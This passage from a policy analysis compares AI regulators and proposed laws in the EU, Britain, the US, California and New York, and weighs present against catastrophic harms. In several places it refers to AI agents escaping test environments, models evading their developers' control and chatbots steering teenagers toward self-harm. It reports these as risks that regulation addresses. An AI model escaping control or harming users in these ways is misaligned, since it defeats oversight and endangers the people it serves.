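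| December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | National authorities |
| August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | Rules for AI inside products that have their own safety laws, such as toys | National authorities |

The AI Office also supervises a product when the same company makes both the product and the model it uses, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The office may therefore have to consider both whether a model could help someone build a weapon and whether the chatbot running on it manipulates children. If another firm builds a companion app on the same model, a national authority supervises the app.

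### California and New York

California passed its frontier-model law and its chatbot law within weeks of each other in 2025, and both took effect on January 1, 2026. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

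The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of a few listed causes, such as help with weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Sixty separate suicides after conversations with a chatbot would not meet this definition, even if the chatbot clearly caused them.

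Those deaths come under the other law, SB 243. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding when a user mentions suicide. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not a person, and take steps to keep sexual material from them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Enforcement therefore depends less on any office's budget, though it does depend on injured people finding a lawyer.

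New York's law on AI companions came first and has applied since November 2025. Like California's, it requires a procedure for suicidal users and reminders that the companion is not human. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. The state's frontier-model law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles California's, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the state is creating an office to oversee them inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Developers will pay for that office, which is closer to the drug and pesticide fees than to California's use of an existing emergency agency.

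The federal government has tried to curb state AI laws in general. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes a December 2025 order telling agencies to challenge state rules, and a White House proposal in March 2026 for a single national standard. The December order said the proposal should leave child-safety laws alone, which gives the chatbot laws some protection the frontier laws lack. The Justice Department's first prominent intervention was against a third kind of law. According to Pillsbury (2026), it joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

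### Which designs they use

Measured against the four designs, every one of these governments has chosen some form of split between agencies:

| Government | Mainly speculative harms | Mainly present harms | Departures from a clean split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute | Ofcom and other existing regulators | The institute also works on fraud and child abuse images |
| United States | CAISSI, with security agencies | FTC | One task force coordinates both |
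| European Union | AI Office | National authorities | The AI Office also supervises developers' own chatbots |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Private lawsuits | The attorney general can act on both |
| New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services, from 2027 | Attorney general | The attorney general will enforce both laws in court |

The EU's AI Office comes closest to a merged design, at least for the largest companies, but it is probably better described as internally split because it has separate units, including one for AI safety.

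None of these governments has an outside monitor like the wildlife agencies that EPA must consult. In Britain, companies decide whether to release a model, so a monitor would have no government decision to review. The closest equivalent is the EU's panel of independent scientists, which can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model. The AI Office must consider the alert but need not act on it.

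### Has either kind of harm crowded out the other?

Few of these bodies have staff who could work on both present and speculative harms, which is what leads to crowding out in the simple two-task model. An Ofcom investigator could not easily switch to testing models for biological knowledge, and the California families who sue under SB 243 take no staff away from the Office of Emergency Services. Any crowding out is more likely in the AI Office, the offices of state attorneys general and the budgets that ministers divide between bodies.

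The difference in progress between rules on present and speculative harms is clearest in the EU, where, on the surface, speculative harms went first. The duties on general-purpose models began on time in August 2025, while the rules on hiring, credit and policing, where people are already complaining of unfair treatment, were delayed by 16 months.

The delay to the high-risk rules has better explanations than crowding out by work on models. Those rules depend on technical standards, and the European standards bodies fell behind in writing them. The model rules needed only a code of practice, and even that arrived two months late. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, a task that AI Office staff were not responsible for. Companies and several governments had also lobbied for a delay, and the Commission wanted to cut regulation generally. There may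 still have been some competition for staff inside the Commission, which missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidance on which uses count as high-risk. Nothing published shows whether anyone moved from that guidance to work on models.

In 2024 the British government gave existing regulators a total of £10 million to build up their knowledge of AI. It had started the AI Security Institute's predecessor with £100 million, and the institute has since received much more. The ten-to-one ratio between these initial sums exaggerates the difference in effort, because the regulators also have their own budgets and Ofcom charges the companies it regulates. In 2025 ministers publicly redefined the institute's purpose to exclude work on bias.

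The American record does not clearly show work on present or speculative harms crowding out the other. CAISI does only one kind of work, yet it has a tiny budget and no director, and it is unclear whether it may publish. It looks more like EPA's hormone programme, whose troubles came largely from leaders who did not want it, than like an office overwhelmed by present harms. It drew attention in 2026 after the Mythos model and the escapes of AI agents, so hazards that had become easier to demonstrate helped it more than the mandate it had held since 2023. The FTC's retreat in the Rytr case suggests that CAISI's weakness did not strengthen consumer protection.

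The task force could change this, because its agenda is the only place where the two federal mandates compete directly. Its members include the FTC chairman, who has many consumer duties, unlike the intelligence director, who also belongs to it. All four goals with deadlines concern the companies' control of their own models, and none specifically concerns chatbots and children. After two months, it is too early to call that neglect, particularly as the FTC can still bring cases by itself.

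It is also too early to judge the states. California's Office of Emergency Services is to publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports from 2027, and companion chatbot companies start reporting to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention in July 2027. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, stresses that California is still making the choices that will determine how SB 53 works. New York's chatbot law has a 14-month head start over its frontier law, but that reflects the start dates legislators chose. From January, the attorney general will enforce both laws and can assign the same lawyers to either.

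## Proposals for an AI regulator and how far the older cases apply

Since 2023, advocates of AI regulation have argued over whether attention to speculative harms takes attention away from present ones. The answer affects how a regulator should be organised. Giving both kinds of harm to one office is risky if they compete for attention, but separating them is wasteful if the same tests and reports serve both.

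### The claim that speculative harms are a distraction

In 2023 Alex Hanna and Emily Bender urged readers of Scientific American to concentrate on the harm AI was already doing instead of "end-of-humanity hype", and Nature's editors took a similar line that year. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, summarise the criticism as being that talk of future machines draws attention from demonstrated harms, which suits technology companies. *Big bang, low bar* replies to Nature's editors that the more disastrous a failure would be, the lower its probability must be before officials can ignore it. That is a good reason to study speculative harms, but it does not settle whose budget should pay for the work.

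*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) explains how the distraction might work inside an institution. If officials define safety as preventing catastrophes from future systems, projects on present harms lose priority and politicians stop consulting the experts on those harms. Developers can also talk about safety while resisting rules on the products they already sell. Something like this happened in Britain in 2025, when ministers told the AI Security Institute not to focus on bias, although other regulators remained responsible for it.

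A law about catastrophes can also weaken protection against ordinary harms, even if no agency reassigns staff. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that dealt with catastrophic risk and loss of control but would also have overridden state AI laws for three years. Brad Carson, head of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would prevent state lawmakers from addressing new harms. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, however, the draft covered only state rules on developing AI and left states free to regulate deployment, where most harm to consumers occurs.

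### What the survey experiments measured

Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across topics. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was or how much it would matter.

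The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the May study, participants who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, which just missed significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger June study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Participants also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophic ones.

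These experiments measure public concern just after people read some headlines, not how an agency behaves. A participant can raise one rating without lowering another, whereas an office with ten testers has to choose what they work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The experiments do make it less likely that present harms will be neglected because voters lose interest in them and legislators follow.

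### The case that both harms need the same tools

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024), the American law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin argue that regulators need to oversee AI from design to deployment whichever harm worries them. One of their examples is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Testers looking for toxic text also learn how easily people can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains. Likewise, if legislators required government screening because of present harms, officials would have a better chance of catching a dangerous model before release.

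*AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) lists policies that both camps could support for their own reasons. These include hiring more experts into government, better ways to measure AI systems, independent audits, a public record of incidents and clear liability. Arnold and Toner suggest an AI version of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American companies. They also warn that the feud between the camps helps lobbyists who oppose both.

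In the simple two-task model, this is a claim that k is negative, meaning that work on one harm makes work on the other easier. That is probably true of legal powers and records, since a right to inspect models or a database of incidents would serve both purposes. The specialist work overlaps much less. Testing hiring software for bias requires data on job applicants and knowledge of employment law, while testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon requires biologists, some with access to secret information. Two offices could therefore share powers and records without sharing many staff.

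Tokson and colleagues also expected fear of catastrophe to win support for rules that would help with discrimination and privacy. The limited evidence suggests that concern about present harms may instead help win support for rules against catastrophe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, whereas warnings of extinction have not led to sustained mobilisation. A regulator of speculative harms may therefore need public anger about present harms to get its budget.

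### The case for separate bodies

Taylor Owen, who studies media and technology policy at McGill University, argued for separating consumer protection from emergency powers over AI in evidence to Canadian MPs published on openparliament.ca. Owen thought an online harms regulator could best protect consumers, because the duties Canada had planned for social media, such as assessing and disclosing risks, could also apply to chatbots. Emergency powers would address another set of risks, which Owen said governments should treat as "fundamentally different".

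The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction between frontier models and relatively simple tools that make predictions from past data, such as software that ranks job applicants. The two differ greatly in purpose and in how they fail.

This is a strong argument for treating hiring software separately but a weaker one for chatbots, because one frontier model can both run a companion app and answer questions about viruses. Separate oversight can also treat some harms as less important than others. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, supports compulsory independent checks for catastrophic risks and describes a voluntary scheme for risks such as a chatbot steering a teenager towards self-harm. Under that arrangement, teenagers would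 have the weaker protection, even though families already blame chatbots for deaths.

### A licensing agency for frontier models

Licensing was a popular idea in 2023, when OpenAI supported it, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gave the main reasons for special rules on frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers cannot reliably prevent people from misusing a released model or stop its capabilities from spreading. The paper proposed standards, registration and reporting. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed a regulator that would issue three tiers of licence and prohibit capabilities such as unauthorised self-copying.

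By December 2026 three detailed proposals were before Congress, each of which would create a regulator of frontier models in the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| Proposal | Who would test models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developer needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them |
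| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so states could keep regulating companion chatbots and oversight would stay split between agencies. The SAFE draft would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, which could stop AI from carrying out AI research without people. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

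California may also act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the state unveiled proposals in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories.

The effect of a missed deadline matters in any such scheme. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan in which the federal testing centre would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation. The developer would therefore lose nothing if the evaluation were late, just as pesticide makers lose nothing when re-reviews are late.

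### A department for AI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in a bill that Sanders introduced on September 3, 2026. It would create a cabinet-level agency to regulate advanced AI, according to MeriTalk. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would require companies to pause advanced development until the agency was running and had set clear rules. It would also permanently ban companies from building superintelligence, which it defines partly as matching or exceeding human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Some of today's models might arguably meet that definition already.

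The pause would give companies a reason to want the agency to open quickly, whereas they usually benefit from delay. They would probably lobby for the money to staff it, though they might also press it to approve weak rules.

Others want a new agency because AI affects every industry. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* argues that piecemeal action by existing regulators is not a national policy, and notes that the FTC's main statute dates from 1914. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 would also address catastrophic risks and other harms together, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

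### Amodei's plan for tests and outside evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for frontier AI overall. The evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has already begun working with some voluntarily. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already has a 14-day version of this wait.

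Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, concentrates on speculative harms and would leave child safety and consumer protection to US states. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first.

Resident evaluators can watch for problems that a test of a finished model would miss. Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a related case for regulating the developer as a whole, because some dangers come from other parts of its operations, for example if an employee sabotages the systems that keep a model under control.

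### Existing regulators, and the critics of a new one

The main alternative is to leave AI to the agencies that already oversee each industry. The Center for Data Innovation's *There Is No Master Regulator for All Human Decision Making* (2023) argues that regulators need to know the industry, because harm in consumer finance differs greatly from harm elsewhere. An opinion article in The Hill argues that a new AI agency would lack the Federal Railroad Administration's understanding of railways. It also predicts that the agency would take years to set up and would add another layer of red tape.

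These objections apply mainly to a single agency covering every use of AI. They apply less to one that tests frontier models for loss-of-control risks and the ability to help with weapons, which no railway or finance regulator is equipped to do. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* suggests clarifying what existing British regulators must do, and perhaps later adding a regulator for safety problems specific to frontier AI.

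Regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator, is a more serious objection. The Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing* lists it as one of two main obstacles, the other being the difficulty of saying what expertise an AI agency would have. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

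Anthropic could gain from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, but the rules could still be useful. Bills that exempt smaller developers from the heaviest duties reduce this advantage. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for instance, required annual audits only for developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, also worries about capture, but its concern is how governments might fund an agency. It cites a 2022 estimate that company fees pay for 65 percent of the FDA's work. Companies negotiate the terms every five years and receive regular reports on whether the agency has met its deadlines. New York's office for frontier models, which developers will pay for, could face similar pressure.

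### Drugs, and a market without a gate

In June, Amodei compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that shares its title with Anthropic's framework. The comparison with drugs holds well for rare failures. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million, a developer that tests it in 100,000 conversations has a less than 10 percent chance of seeing even one failure. If the public then holds 100 million conversations a day with it, about 100 of them a day will contain such advice.

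AI also has an advantage over drugs here, because a company that runs a model on its own computers may have records of users' conversations with it and can change or withdraw the model quickly. A regulator would need a legal right to use those records, with protection for users' privacy.

The AI Now Institute finds the comparison with the FDA weaker on approval. The FDA is powerful because a company cannot market a drug without its permission, and AI has no equivalent requirement. It is also hard to define when an AI system enters the market. If developing a system for internal use counted, Walmart would be an AI company, while other firms buy a model and adjust it. The institute also criticises using computing power to decide which systems face oversight, because the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations excluded every system then in use and a system's danger depends heavily on where people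 use it.

Even a well-designed approval process before sale might come too late to prevent loss of control. An AI agent could escape its test environment before the company has sold anything, whereas an unapproved drug in a company's laboratory cannot harm the public by itself. The SAFE draft accounts for this risk and would have models tested before companies use them internally.

An American regulator would also have less freedom than its predecessors to stretch old laws. In 1986 the White House could rely on existing statutes to oversee engineered crops. The institute points out that in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. In 2022 the Court had required clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance. A law on AI would therefore have to spell out the regulator's powers.

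### Pesticides, and one model with many uses

EPA approves a pesticide's uses crop by crop on the label, but a general-purpose model may do thousands of jobs that its developer never listed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that this undermines the EU's AI Act, which sorts products largely by intended use and models largely by computing power. Neither measure captures what an agent does once it is running, so an agent can become more dangerous without triggering stricter duties. Responsibility is also spread among the developer, the firm that deploys the agent and the user.

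Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* proposes a single British regulator for AI models themselves. The law already has separate rules for how people drive and for car features such as seatbelts. A regulator could likewise ask a few frontier companies to make their models hard to misuse, instead of asking thousands of app makers who cannot change the models.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) is more cautious, treating technical thresholds as a last resort, justified where the harm could be catastrophic or irreversible. But the pesticide case gives some support for regulating the product as well as its uses, since withdrawing an organophosphate protected both the people who ate the crop and those who picked it.

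### Engineered organisms, and products that keep changing

Engineered bacteria are the closest match to an AI model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall either once it is released. Regulators began with strict rules for the bacteria and relaxed them as evidence came in. That worked partly because the laboratory strain K-12 stayed much the same, so each year without an accident made the next year's work look safer. A new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, which makes an earlier clean record less reassuring. Companies also modify models after release, whereas a drug's ingredients stay fixed unless regulators approve a change. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by counting the computing power used in substantial modifications towards its threshold, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

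### The grid, and rules that arrive late

Grid regulators depend on the industry's engineers to write their standards, and AI regulators will similarly depend on a handful of developers. Because there are only about five frontier laboratories, however, the Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testers could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

Utilities have a stronger reason than AI developers to prevent accidents, since a blackout costs them sales. A developer might bear little of the damage if a stranger used its model in an attack. The SAFE draft's liability rules, which cover unintended actions that models take against outsiders, address only part of this problem.

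The speed of AI development is a larger difference. Even the grid's unusually quick rule against physical attacks took eight months. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. A detailed standard for one model could be obsolete before it took effect. Rules on developers, such as a duty to admit evaluators, would stay useful longer.

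Waiting also has drawbacks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the example of the early internet to argue that initial choices about design and governance shape what is possible later.

### Accidents that may leave no second chance

Regulators of the older technologies learned much of what they know from accidents. The 2003 blackout led to compulsory grid standards, and Vioxx led to new powers for the FDA. But an engineered epidemic or a lasting loss of control over AI might kill too many people, or disable too many institutions, for a government to correct its rules afterwards.

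*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 specialists assessed 24 risks for the period 2025 to 2030. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the specialists put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 percent or more for 18 of the risks. With cost-effective precautions, that number fell to five. A catastrophe could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so the figures do not imply that the specialists expected mass deaths from 18 causes. The figures are also judgements, because such events have little or no historical record.

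The study compares AI with aviation, drugs and nuclear power, where the public is most exposed to harm but manufacturers and regulators are mainly responsible for preventing it. It concludes that users and downstream firms would act too late to prevent the most severe harms from a model itself. This is the best argument for checking models before release, and for doing some of those checks before internal use.

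Regulators can have warning of a catastrophe before the first one happens. FERC set rules for an extreme solar storm by extrapolating from smaller ones, and regulators could do the same with cases of AI agents escaping test environments. The extrapolation may mislead, since a more capable model could fail in ways that smaller incidents did not reveal. It also depends on companies reporting their incidents, and the gene therapy trials showed that a duty to report may not be enough.
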